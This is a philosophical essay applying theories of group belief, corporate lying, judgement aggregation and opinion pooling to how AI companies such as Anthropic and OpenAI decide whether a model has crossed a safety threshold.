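A hypothetical company's safety framework lets a committee of seven decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The threshold, copied from the first route in Anthropic's, is that the model could replace all the researchers at no more than five times the cost. The committee may consider only approved tests, and the new model fell short on those.

Two of the seven members believe the model has not crossed the threshold. Three have watched it run projects in their own teams and believe it has. The other two can't decide. All seven still agree to adopt "not crossed" as the company's position, because their rules support that conclusion.

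If a company believes what most of its operative members believe, this company has no belief about the threshold. Only three of the seven think the model has crossed it, and two think it hasn't.

On Gilbert's account, the committee believes that the model has not crossed the threshold, because all seven members agreed to this in front of one another. Their private doubts matter no more than Roz's pacifism. On Tuomela's account, the company believes it too, and employees who learn of the verdict ought to accept it at work. De Ridder thinks that people can endorse a group's procedure simply by joining the group, so the employees needn't have voted to give the committee this power.

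Treating the verdict as the company's belief has some advantages, because the verdict predicts what the company will do much better than interviews with the seven members would. The company will presumably release the model under its ordinary rules and tell its customers that the model is below the threshold.

Much of the divergence in this case comes from omitting the words "on the approved tests." All seven can sincerely believe that the model falls short on the approved tests. The company could believe this too under Shokri's account, in which a group's belief depends on what its members believe given the group's own considerations. "The model has not crossed the threshold" is a stronger claim, and five of the seven wouldn't make it in their own names. The company could avoid the problem by publishing the qualified claim.

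### The company that cannot lie

Now suppose that all seven members of a "launch committee" believe the model has crossed the threshold. They know that admitting this would delay a launch, so they agree that the company's official position will be "not crossed", and the company publishes it.

In Lackey's best-known case against joint acceptance, the directors of a tobacco company all believe that smoking is addictive and causes disease. Because of the money at stake, they jointly adopt the official position that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful, and they put this in all the company's advertising.

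The company seems to be lying, but if Gilbert's account is right, it isn't. Lackey defines lying as stating a claim that one believes to be false, with the intention of deceiving someone about it. The directors have done everything that Gilbert requires for a group belief, so on her account the company believes that smoking is harmless. It therefore doesn't believe that its advertisements are false, and doesn't meet Lackey's definition. For the same reason, the launch committee's company wouldn't be lying either.

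Lackey makes the same point about bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. In her example, an oil company's managers agree that the chemicals they are spraying on a spill are safe. They don't care whether this is true and only want to protect the company's money and reputation. On the joint acceptance account, the company now sincerely believes the chemicals are safe. An AI company could likewise come to believe its model has not crossed a threshold if a careless safety committee agreed on "not crossed" without opening the test report.

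Lackey thinks any theory of group belief must be able to tell beliefs from lies and bullshit. A review of her book *The Epistemology of Groups* quotes her as calling this requirement "non-negotiable". Her own theory, the Group Agent Account, brings back the beliefs of individuals. Ball gives its two conditions. A group believes a claim if and only if:

1. a significant percentage of its operative members believe the claim; and
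2. adding together the bases of their beliefs, meaning the reasons and evidence they rest on, gives a set of beliefs that is not substantively incoherent.

The summative account implies that the launch committee's company is lying, and the headcount condition implies the same if the members' reasons fit together. Nobody on the careless committee has a belief either way, so its company has none and is bullshitting.

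Lackey motivates the coherence condition with an example about 99 prison guards, who know that only Alan, Bart or Chris could be planning an escape. A third of them believe that only Alan is planning one, a third only Bart, and a third only Chris. All 99 therefore believe that someone is planning an escape. But for each suspect, 66 guards believe he isn't planning one, so if the group believes what the majority believes, it also believes that nobody is. Lackey avoids the contradiction by arguing that the guards' reasons don't fit together, so the group doesn't have a justified belief that someone is planning an escape.

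The Group Agent Account works less well for the committee that followed its rules. About 29% of its members believe that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, and about 43% believe that it has. If a quarter counts as a significant percentage, the company could believe both. The coherence condition doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the reasons for each belief separately. If a significant percentage means more than half, the company believes neither.

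Suppose, too, that the two members who think the model hasn't crossed the threshold have different reasons. One thinks it can do all the researchers' work but costs ten times as much as they do. The other thinks it is cheap but can't do all the work. Together, their reasons imply that the model both can and can't do all the work, so the company would fail the coherence condition even if these two were its only operative members.

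That seems too strict. It would be strange to say that a company doesn't believe a claim when both of its decision-makers believe it and have published it. Ball questions whether the coherence condition belongs in a definition of belief. He thinks the relations between members' reasons probably affect how readily the group will give up a belief, and this fits the example. If the model's running costs fell by half, one of the two would conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, and the other wouldn't.

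Ball also disagrees with Lackey about lying. Suppose the launch committee is wrong, and the model is below the threshold. Lackey would still say that the company lied, because it believed its statement was false. Ball thinks it tried to lie and failed, because lying means intentionally saying something false. His definition may be closer to ordinary usage, but it would make accusations of lying about thresholds very hard to prove, because a critic would have to show which side of the threshold the model was on, and often nobody can settle that.

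### Can joint acceptance survive the tobacco company?

A defender of Gilbert could say that the directors first commit the company to the truth about smoking, and then commit it to spreading the opposite. Lackey replies that the directors can skip the first step. They all know that smoking is dangerous, but on Gilbert's account shared knowledge isn't enough for a group belief. The defense also doesn't work for bullshit, where the company had no earlier belief to contradict.

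In a 2020 online discussion of Lackey's argument, held by the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society, the philosopher Bill Wringe suggested looking at what the company does. Tobacco companies looked for studies that would muddy the evidence and lobbied doctors, which made sense only if smoking was harmful. Perhaps, he proposed, a group believes what its members have agreed on unless its behaviour makes better sense on the opposite assumption. Lackey answered that really good liars behave just as believers do. She added that believers don't always act on their beliefs. She believes that scuba diving is safe and lets her daughter take lessons, but is sometimes too frightened to dive herself.

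An AI company's behaviour is an especially poor guide to what it believes. If a company puts extra safeguards on a model it says has not crossed a threshold, it may secretly think the model has crossed it, or it may just be unsure and careful. Hiding test results from outside evaluators would look more suspicious, though a company might also do that to protect trade secrets.

De Ridder suggests changing the account itself, so that the members must believe that their *procedure* is reliable, meaning likely to lead to true conclusions. He prefers this to requiring every operative member to believe the claim, which would deal with the tobacco company but give up the idea that a group can believe what its members don't. The members of the rule-following committee can meet his condition, because they may think that the approved tests are usually right but wrong this time, as someone can trust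 a thermometer and still doubt one reading. The launch committee can't meet it, since nobody thinks that choosing the most profitable answer is a reliable way to find the truth.

De Ridder accepts that genuine group beliefs are then much rarer than supporters of joint commitment had realised. The hiring committee may not have one, if its members chose Alice to keep the peace. The launch committee's company no longer believes "not crossed", but it doesn't believe "crossed" either, because the members never jointly committed to that. So on Lackey's three-part definition it still isn't lying. To call it a liar, de Ridder would need a weaker definition, which requires only that you assert something you *don't believe* and intend to deceive. Ball points out that Lackey uses this weaker definition in the introduction to her book.

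Townsend wants the members to commit to the claim "as true". They must decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, not whether "not crossed" would be useful for the company to believe. This condition excludes the tobacco company. It also excludes Roz and Mark, which Townsend accepts.

Townsend's condition less clearly excludes a careful group of liars. He approves of another of Gilbert's examples, in which three allied states are bombing a country. Each wants to stop for reasons of its own, but their delegates discuss only whether the bombing is achieving the alliance's goal, and they agree that it isn't. Gilbert says that the alliance has changed its belief for a good reason, because the members' private motives are causes of the new view and not the group's reasons for it. But seven committee members who all want a launch could also discuss only test scores until they reached "not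 crossed", and their minutes would look just like those of an honest committee.

Schwengerer accepts the conclusion that Lackey finds absurd. He agrees that groups lie, citing Purdue Pharma, which claimed that under 1% of patients became addicted to its opioid painkiller and knew that this was false. But he argues that Lackey's tobacco company doesn't lie. He thinks we blame it for intentionally mishandling evidence. If the company itself has the studies as evidence, it has failed to update its belief. If only the individual directors have that evidence, because they agreed as a company to disregard the studies, then the company lacks evidence that it ought to have.

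On this view, a company lies if its members formally agree on one thing and then publish the opposite. But a company could then avoid lying by never formally agreeing on bad news. A safety committee that recorded "crossed" and announced "not crossed" would be lying, while the launch committee, which knew just as much but wrote down less, would only have reasoned poorly. This is a bad rule for companies whose internal records outsiders may need to rely on.

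The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, who replied to Lackey at the 2020 session, thinks this argument gives sincerity too much importance. He imagines that Anansi, the trickster of West African folklore, makes the company's members sincerely believe the results of their own bad reasoning. The company would still have set up its ways of forming beliefs to produce bad results. Bright therefore thinks regulators and the public should judge companies by whether they follow good procedures for finding out the truth.

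This advice is useful to readers of a safety framework, who can't know what seven committee members privately believe but can ask whether the committee would ever have returned the inconvenient verdict. Susanne Burri objected in the same discussion that lying still matters separately from carelessly failing to follow a good procedure. A group that lies hides behind procedures it claims are sound, and it may persuade people that experts reasonably disagree when they don't. Burri seems right, and her point limits Bright's approach, since a dishonest company will make its procedures look as good as it can.

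### What a company says and what it thinks

Some critics, whom Townsend calls rejectionists, reply to the divergence argument that its examples aren't about belief. On their view, Roz and Mark have only *accepted* a claim, which people can do at will and for reasons unrelated to its truth. In Shokri's example, two friends playing chess agree to use a captured black queen as a second white one. They treat it as white for the rest of the game without believing that it is.

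In her work on group speech, Lackey argues that a group can assert something that none of its members asserts, for instance when a company hires an outside lawyer to state its legal position. A company's official statements can then come from an authorised procedure while its beliefs depend on what people inside it think. The committee of seven had the authority to decide what the company would say about its model, but that doesn't mean it could also decide what the company believed.

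This is the most natural description of the launch committee. But anyone who adopts it has to say that the rule-following company may not believe its own verdict either, even though it followed its published rules to reach it and acts on it every day. They may also have to give weight to opinions that never affect anything. Suppose all seven members secretly thought the model was harmless, out of pride in their work, but followed the evidence, recorded "crossed" and imposed every safeguard. If they had similar private reasons, the Group Agent Account would imply that the company believed the model had *not* crossed. Ball's unread policy is also a problem for this view, because nobody at the organization has the belief that seems to guide it.

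Eliminativists about group belief avoid these problems by denying that groups literally believe anything. Quinton came close to this when he called talk of group beliefs "plainly metaphorical". An eliminativist can describe the committee of seven completely: two members think the model hasn't crossed, three think it has, two are unsure, and all of them agreed on what to publish. On this view, there is no further fact about what the company believes, though people could still say "the company believes" because it is convenient.

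The drawback is that lying requires belief, so if groups can't have beliefs, nobody could coherently hold them responsible for lying (Hyska 2023). Lackey argues instead that since groups do lie, they must have beliefs. An eliminativist has to answer that only people lie, which can be very convenient for a company. When Volkswagen faced a scandal over its cars' emissions, it argued that certain individuals were to blame and the company wasn't. In a 1984 case over computer chips, National Semiconductor accepted responsibility as a company but refused to blame any particular employee. If companies can't lie, that admission left the public with a deception and no identifiable liar. An AI company would leave the public in the same position if it published a false verdict and kept its committee members' names and votes secret.

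## How do several people's judgements become one company verdict?

The committee of seven had one question, but a real threshold often contains several, as the second route to Anthropic's automated-research threshold does. Each person can answer every question sensibly, and the group's combined answers can still contradict each other. Judgement aggregation is the study of rules that turn individual yes-or-no judgements into one group judgement. Its best-known result is that no rule of a very natural kind can always prevent such contradictions.

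### Three reviewers and three conditions

In an invented example, Anna, Boris and Clare advise a company that uses a simplified version of Anthropic's second route. The company has met the threshold if it sees or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, AI is a substantial cause of the speed-up, and the trend is likely to bring further acceleration.

Anna has seen the pace of progress double and credits the company's AI agents, but she thinks the easy gains are nearly used up and the pace will soon fall back. Boris expects the pace to double next year and rise further after that, but he attributes this to a huge purchase of chips. Clare thinks AI agents are causing the speed-up and that it will keep growing, but too slowly for the pace to double.

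| | Doubling seen or expected? | AI a substantial cause? | More acceleration to come? | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | yes | no | no |
| Boris | yes | no | yes | no |
| Clare | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer's four answers are consistent with one another, but the majority's answers are not. If the company adopted the majority's answer in every column, it would be saying that all three conditions hold but that the threshold, which consists of those conditions, has not been met.

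The company can avoid this by using a premise-based procedure, in which the reviewers vote on each condition and the company works out the verdict from the results. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the threshold is met. The company can instead use a conclusion-based procedure, in which the reviewers vote only on the verdict. They then decide by three votes to none that the threshold is not met.

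The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986 for courts with several judges, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit called the general version the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that has to take a position on connected questions. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give an example with the same pattern as the table, in which three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority agrees that the danger is serious, a majority that the device would work, and a majority that the loss of pay is bearable, yet all three workers vote against buying it.

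The word "or" can cause the same trouble in reverse. Anna accepts the first condition because she has seen a doubling, and Boris accepts it because he expects one. If the three reviewers voted separately on "we have seen a doubling" and "we expect a doubling", each claim would lose two to one. The condition would fail, even though two of the three think it holds.

### Why a better voting rule doesn't help

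List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider rules that meet three conditions:

1. **Universal domain.** The rule has to work for every possible combination of members' judgements, as long as each member is rational.
2. **Anonymity.** It can't matter who holds which view. If Anna and Boris swapped all their answers, the group's answers would stay the same.
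3. **Systematicity.** The rule has to treat every claim alike. Whether the group accepts a claim depends only on which members accept it, and the same pattern of support always has the same result.

A rational member, in their sense, accepts either a claim or its negation on every question at issue, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from the other claims they accept. The theorem is that no rule meeting the three conditions always makes the *group* rational in this sense. It applies to any group of two or more people who must judge two separate claims and whether both are true.

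The proof is short enough to work through with the same reviewers. Without the condition about further acceleration, the threshold requires only a doubling and a substantial contribution from AI. Anna now thinks the threshold is met, while Boris accepts only the doubling and Clare accepts only the contribution. Two reviewers therefore accept the doubling, two accept the contribution, and two, Boris and Clare, think the conditions are not both met.

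Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three of these claims or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has rejected "not both", so it must accept "both". But "both" implies "doubling", which it has also rejected.

The same thing happens in a larger group with an odd number of members if the extra people split evenly between accepting both claims and rejecting both. A group with an even number of members can split evenly between "both" and "not both", and a rule based only on vote counts can't settle the tie.

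List and Pettit admit that systematicity is the most controversial condition. It isn't obvious why a company should settle a question about the cause of a speed-up in the same way as the final verdict. But weakening this condition a little doesn't solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in which a group can use different rules for different claims. The theorem requires only that the group's view of each claim depend on the members' views of that claim, and that the group adopt any view all its members share. If the questions are connected closely enough, the only rule that meets these requirements and always gives complete and consistent answers is a dictatorship, in which the group copies the same person every time.

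### What each way out costs

Groups do manage to reach consistent verdicts, but they have to give something up.

A company that votes on the conditions gives up systematicity, because it counts votes on everything except the verdict, which it deduces from the conditions. This suits a published threshold quite well, since outsiders can see which conditions the company accepted and check that the verdict follows. But in the invented case, the company would announce that its model had met the threshold even though all three reviewers think it hasn't.

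The result also depends on how the conditions are divided. In Anthropic's text, the second route has only two labelled parts, (a) and (b), and the clause about further acceleration is in (b). If the reviewers voted on (a) and (b), (a) would pass with the votes of Anna and Boris. But (b) would fail by two votes to one, because only Clare accepts everything in it, and the threshold would not be met. The verdict has changed even though the reviewers' opinions have not, so whoever writes the ballot may be able to choose the result.

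People can also disagree about which claims should count as premises. Someone might be more confident that runaway AI progress isn't imminent than they are in any single measurement, and conclude that one of the three conditions must be false. The group could reason the same way, but it couldn't use the votes to choose which condition to reject, because each has the same support.

Voting on the verdict respects what all three reviewers think. But it is then hard to say which condition failed, because a majority of them judged that each one was met. Anthropic promises to publish the reasoning behind its risk assessments as well as the conclusions, so it would have to explain this.

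A company's earlier reports could make this harder. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then has to vote in September on whether to cut other spending. A company that publishes a report every few months could end up in the same position. It might say in spring that progress had doubled and in summer that AI was a substantial cause, and find by autumn that it had already accepted most of the claims that make up the threshold.

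Letting one officer decide gives up anonymity, the requirement that everyone's judgement count equally. If the officer's views are consistent, the company's will be too. But the verdict is only as good as that person's judgement, and what the others know counts only if the officer listens to them. In a milder version, the officer steps in only when the votes conflict, and members can appeal. List and Pettit think company directors implicitly have this kind of authority, with a shareholder revolt as the last resort.

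Two officers make the decision at Anthropic, which is enough for the theorem to apply. The company's policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

The remaining option is for the company to have no view on some questions. If it adopts only what all its reviewers accept, it will say that the threshold is not met and take no position on any of the conditions. That is consistent, though not very informative.

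A large majority can also be enough. If a group votes on *k* questions and accepts only claims supported by more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members, the claims it accepts will never contradict each other or together imply a contradiction. Three conditions and a verdict make four questions, so a committee of twenty would need more than three quarters of its members, or at least sixteen votes, to accept a claim.

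List and Pettit warn that a group with such a demanding rule may end up in "suspended animation". A company with no view on whether its model has crossed a safety threshold must still either add the safeguards or not. If it adds them only after a verdict that the model has crossed the threshold, any five of the twenty members can block them.

A company could also accept the contradiction. List and Pettit reject this because inconsistent judgements are a poor guide to action. A company might still contradict itself by accident if it published its views on the conditions in one document and its verdict in another.

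### Replacing yes and no with probabilities

The problem may seem to come from making people answer yes or no. If the reviewers gave credences instead, a narrow yes would count for less than a confident one.

Suppose Anna gives each of the three conditions a credence of 0.8 and thinks they are independent, so that learning one was true wouldn't change her view of the others. Her credence that all three are true should then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, barely better than even. If she gives each condition 0.7, the result is 0.343. The result drops below one half when her credence in each condition is below about 0.79. Someone who thinks each condition is probably true can therefore reasonably think the threshold has probably not been met.

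Voting can create a dilemma even when the reviewers agree. If three reviewers each give three independent conditions a probability of 0.7, and vote for whatever they think is more likely than not, they will unanimously accept each condition. But they will also unanimously reject the claim that all three are true, because its probability is only about 0.34.

The conditions are probably not independent. For example, if AI is causing the speed-up, further acceleration is more likely. An expert who gives each of the three conditions a probability of 0.7 could consistently give all three together any probability from 0.1 to 0.7, so a company needs to know how its experts think the conditions are connected.

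Under Anthropic's policy, AI's role in the speed-up need only be "plausible", while further acceleration must seem "likely". The policy doesn't put numbers on these words, but suppose a 30% chance is enough for "plausible" and a 60% chance is enough for each of the other two conditions. If the conditions are independent, Anthropic could correctly declare the threshold met while thinking there was only about an 11% chance (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6) that all three were true.

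The obvious way to get one credence for the whole company is to average the members' credences, which is called linear pooling. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* gives the example of three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. Their average is 50%. If the third is less of a specialist and gets half as much weight as each of the others, the average falls to 46%.

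A known fault of averaging is that it can make a group treat claims as connected when every member thinks they are independent. Suppose each reviewer gives a probability of 0.9 to each of the two conditions they accept and 0.2 to the one they reject. If they all think the conditions are independent, each will put the chance that the threshold is met at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 16%, so the average of their verdicts is also about 16%.

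But the average credence in each condition is about 67%, and multiplying those three averages gives about 30%. Averaging the conditions first therefore nearly doubles the company's credence in a crossing. Using credences removes the flat contradiction, since both numbers are well below half, but the company still has to choose whether to average people's credences in the conditions or in the verdict.

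Dietrich and List point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) that many other pooling rules have the same fault. They also doubt that a group should always preserve its members' judgements of independence, since some are accidental and don't reflect any insight into causes. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two* (2014), they develop a premise-based approach, in which the group first pools credences about the basic claims and then lets the results constrain its credences about other claims.

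The company's credence can also depend on whether it pools its officers' views before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose two officers are waiting for next month's data. One thinks there is an 80% chance that the data will show a speed-up, and a 90% chance that the company has met the threshold if they do. The other puts these chances at 20% and 30%. The data then show a speed-up. If the officers update their own views and the company then averages them, its credence is 60%. If the company averages their views before the data arrive and then updates the average, its credence is 78%.

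The second method produces a higher number because it gives more weight to the officer who predicted the data better. Elkin and Pettigrew think that may be a good thing. But they also imagine a board that is liable for injuries if its "corporate credence" that the injuries would happen was above some level. If that level were 70% here, the company would be liable under one method but not the other.

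Dietrich and List argue that averaging can be justified as a fair summary of what people think, but not as a way of making the best use of the group's evidence. If three reviewers each started at even odds and reached 70% from entirely separate evidence, their combined evidence would support a credence of about 93%, while the average would stay at 70%. The average may therefore be a poor estimate of whether a model has crossed the threshold, even though it is a reasonable summary of what people at the company think.

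### When more reviewers help

In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting a majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains his theorem and its modern versions. If every member of a group has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, adding members makes the majority more likely to be right, with a probability that approaches certainty as the group grows.

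Suppose each reviewer is independently right 70% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of 0.343 + 0.441, or about 78%. With seven reviewers it is about 87%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right about 35% of the time, which is worse than a single reviewer.

The same reasoning can help a company choose between voting on the conditions and voting on the verdict. Suppose the three reviewers are each right about each condition 70% of the time, again with independent errors. If the threshold has been met, they will reach the correct verdict 48% of the time by voting on each condition, but only 27% of the time by voting on the verdict. Voting on the verdict does worse because a reviewer votes "met" only after getting all three conditions right.

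The vote on the conditions also produces more false alarms. If only two of the three conditions are true, it wrongly finds that the threshold has been met 13% of the time, compared with 6% for a vote on the verdict. Missing a real crossing is probably the worse mistake for a threshold meant to warn of danger, which is a reason to vote on the conditions. Still, neither method catches even half of the real crossings in this example.

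These figures are too optimistic for an AI company, because its reviewers mostly look at the same data. A secret ballot stops them from influencing each other's votes, but it doesn't make their errors independent. If a test is misleading, it will probably mislead all of them. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that many expert panels are in this position.

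Suppose the company's tests are sound 80% of the time, and each reviewer is right 80% of the time when the tests are sound but only 30% of the time when they are misleading. A single reviewer is then right 70% of the time overall. If the reviewers' errors were independent, a majority of seven would be right 87% of the time, but because they all rely on the same tests, the figure is about 80%. Adding a thousand more reviewers would hardly help, because a large group will nearly always be wrong when the tests are misleading. A second, different test would help more.

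Shared incentives can have a similar effect. If all the reviewers own shares in the company and expect a "crossed" verdict to delay a launch, they may all lean towards "not crossed". They could still be right most of the time. If one model in ten crosses the threshold, a reviewer who always says "not crossed" is right 90% of the time but misses every crossing, and a majority vote of such reviewers would do no better. That is why some modern versions of Condorcet's theorem require members to be right more often than not both when the answer is yes and when it is no.

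Discussion before a vote lets reviewers share evidence, which can make each of them more accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that diverse groups have the most to gain from discussion. But it also makes reviewers' votes more alike. In the extreme case, everyone copies a respected colleague, and seven votes carry no more information than one.

Discussion can also help with the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit describe a result by List about groups whose members can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. If the group has an odd number of members, the majority's answers will match those of the person in the middle, so they will be consistent. Anna, Boris and Clare can't line up like this. Each is the only one to say no to one of the conditions, so each would have to stand at an end, but a line has only two ends. If discussion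 persuaded them to see the matter as a scale from sceptical to alarmed, the contradiction would disappear.

A company could get much of the benefit of both independent judgement and group discussion by asking reviewers to estimate how likely it is that the model has crossed the threshold, once before they discuss it and again afterwards. The first estimates would show how much the reviewers disagreed on their own, and the second would show how they weighed each other's evidence.

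### What the companies disclose

Anthropic's policy specifies who takes part in a verdict but gives little detail on how their judgements combine. It doesn't specify whether the two officers settle the conditions one at a time or how much weight an expert's objection should have. Because colleagues all comment on the same draft, their opinions are less independent than if each had started from the raw results.

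The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the internal feedback along with the finished report, so they can see whether people disagreed. The public has less information. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough below its thresholds. It still says it can't give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Readers can examine the premises of a written case, but they can't tell from it whether both officers accepted every premise or only the conclusion.

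OpenAI uses the one-officer solution twice, once for the chair of its Safety Advisory Group and once for company leadership. This settles whose view prevails in a disagreement, but outsiders can't tell how the decision-maker reached a "holistic judgment" from the evidence. Google DeepMind faces a different risk because it uses several councils, whose findings could together imply a verdict that none of them had considered. This could happen if one council judged how capable a model was and another judged what had caused the improvement.

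### Is the company an agent in its own right?

List and Pettit also argue that a group that pursues purposes over time has to keep its judgements reasonably consistent, which they call "collectivising reason". It can guarantee consistency only by being less responsive to its members, for instance by sometimes overruling a majority. So the group's judgement on a particular claim may depend on its rules and other commitments, and may differ from what a survey of its members would show.

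This gives some support to the idea that a company can be an agent in its own right. If the invented company votes on the conditions, it will announce that its model has met the threshold, add safeguards and defend its reasons, even though Anna, Boris and Clare all think the verdict is wrong. It would be hard to explain these actions from their beliefs about the threshold without also knowing what procedure the company had adopted.

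But the theorem doesn't show that the company *believes* the verdict. List and Pettit model judgements as acts of assent and dissent, so a rejectionist can grant the proof and still say the company has only accepted the verdict.

The argument for a separate agent is also weaker when one person decides everything, because the company's verdicts are then that person's verdicts and the company may have no separate view of its own. Anthropic is close to that position, since two officers make the final determination. Its view could still differ from both of theirs if they compromised like the hiring committee or deferred to their rules like the committee of seven.

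## Is treating a model as over the threshold the same as believing that it is?

People who handle guns learn to treat every gun as loaded. Someone who has just emptied a pistol and checked it twice still won't point it at a friend, and nobody concludes that she thinks it's loaded.

Similarly, since 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each put extra safeguards on a model while saying they hadn't established that it had reached the relevant threshold. Some philosophers think companies can act on claims but can't believe them, so a company could only ever treat its model as over the threshold. Others think a company believes whatever best explains its conduct, in which case the extra safeguards might be a sign that it believes this.

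### Accepting a claim without believing it

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance around 1990. For Cohen, you believe a claim if you are disposed to feel that it is true when you think about it. You accept it if you adopt a policy of using it as a premise in deciding what to do or what else to think. A lawyer accepts that her client is innocent when she plans his defence, whether or not she believes it.

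She can choose to accept this for a purpose and drop it when the trial is over, but people can't choose their beliefs that way. If you have just watched a model break into a well-defended computer, no bonus will make you believe that it can't, though a large one might get you to say it can't.

K. Brad Wray, Anthonie Meijers and Raul Hakli used this distinction against the idea of group belief. Wray argued that groups take up their views to reach their goals, which is a mark of acceptance. Hakli's argument, which *On Behalf of Knowledge-First Collective Epistemology* (Simion, Carter and Kelp, 2022) summarises and then criticises, was about how views form. You believe that you are reading a page as soon as you see it, without deciding to. A jury can't come to a view in this way, because its members have to agree on one. So, on Hakli's argument, a jury can accept but not believe that the defendant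 is innocent.

On this view, a determination is a clear case of acceptance. At Anthropic, two officers read a report and reach a verdict because the company needs one before it can go ahead. We could therefore ask only what Anthropic has decided to assume, and it would be a mistake to ask whether it believes that its model has crossed a threshold.

Simion and colleagues reply that people form plenty of ordinary beliefs by slow reasoning. Small children and animals form most of theirs automatically, adults do so less, and groups may simply do so even less. Groups also seem to know things that nobody in them has agreed on. The best example is Edwin Hutchins's study of how a ship's crew brings it into port. Each sailor does one small job, and the crew as a whole knows the ship's speed and heading, even if no single sailor has considered them. This knowledge isn't acceptance, because acceptance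 takes a decision and nobody in the crew made one.

An AI company could come to a view of its model in the same way. The security team might lock down the model because its hacking scores are high, while the sales team stops offering it to unknown customers and the lawyers ask for more insurance. Together they would be treating the model as dangerous before any committee had considered the question. Simion and colleagues add that groups can have biases, which nobody votes for. If a company habitually underrated the dangers of its own models, it would be hard to describe what was wrong with the company using Hakli's account.

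Hakli could answer that a reasoner who forms a belief can't choose the conclusion. Someone adding up a column of figures decides to add them but doesn't decide the total, whereas a committee can vote for any total it likes. But a committee that honestly follows its rules has little more freedom than the person adding the figures. A committee that reaches its verdict because it wants to launch a product is choosing. Cohen's distinction therefore seems more useful for distinguishing between company verdicts than for distinguishing companies from people.

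### Reading belief off conduct

Deborah Tollefsen, in *Organizations as True Believers* (2002), defended interpretationism about companies, drawing on the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. We work out what people believe by asking which beliefs and goals would make sense of what they do. According to interpretationists, having a belief is just fitting such an explanation well. So they think a company has whatever beliefs we can ascribe to it to explain and predict its behaviour.

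List and Pettit took a related view, functionalism, in their later book *Group Agency* (2011). For a functionalist, a belief is any state that changes with the evidence and combines with goals to produce action. A line in a company's risk report could be such a state, as long as people revise it when new test results come in and consult it before they act.

On either view, it doesn't matter whether anyone chose the verdict or felt it to be true. Suppose two officers sign a verdict of "not crossed". The company releases the model, plans its budget and briefs its customers accordingly, and it would reverse all of this if new tests came out badly. A functionalist would say this company believes its model has not crossed the threshold.

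A company doesn't necessarily believe everything it acts on. Suppose a gun owner is careful where she points her pistol because she follows a safety rule. She says the pistol is empty, doesn't unload it again, and would be astonished if it went off. Her behaviour as a whole makes sense only if she believes it is empty. So functionalists can also distinguish treating a model as over the threshold from believing that it is, but they have to look at what else the company does.

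### From "could not rule out" to "meets"

Anthropic made its first precautionary classification in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model over it needed a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had "not determined" whether Opus 4 required these protections, but applied them "as a precautionary measure" because it "could not rule out the need".

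Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tried before. These results were some evidence of danger, but Anthropic had decided soon after launching Sonnet 3.7 that it would protect its next top model. It wanted the protections ready before it might need them, and it wanted to start improving them. Neither reason depends on whether Opus 4 could help anyone make a weapon, so the decision was acceptance in Cohen's sense.

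In the same report, Anthropic wrote that it had determined that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections. This was a finding about the model, which Anthropic could hardly have adopted for practical reasons. Hakli would have to call both verdicts acceptances, which hides the difference between them.

Anthropic followed through on the precaution. It ran programs that screened conversations with Opus 4 live and blocked a narrow range of answers about weapons. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, since the weights are so large that a thief would need time to copy them. Anthropic kept testing Opus 4 and said it might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. About a year later, it was still using the phrase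 "we treat the model as having" for Mythos 5.

Anthropic presented applying ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as optional, because its policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution". But in the same announcement, it said the policy required stronger protections for any model it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below a threshold. If Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, this requirement seems to have applied already. A reader commenting on the post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about how the company distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one that it treated as if it had, a distinction that probably made no difference to the company's duties.

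OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code for a user. OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's Boaz Barak, who couldn't say for sure that the model had this ability but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests that might be aimed at making a bioweapon, and OpenAI also flagged suspicious requests for experts to review.

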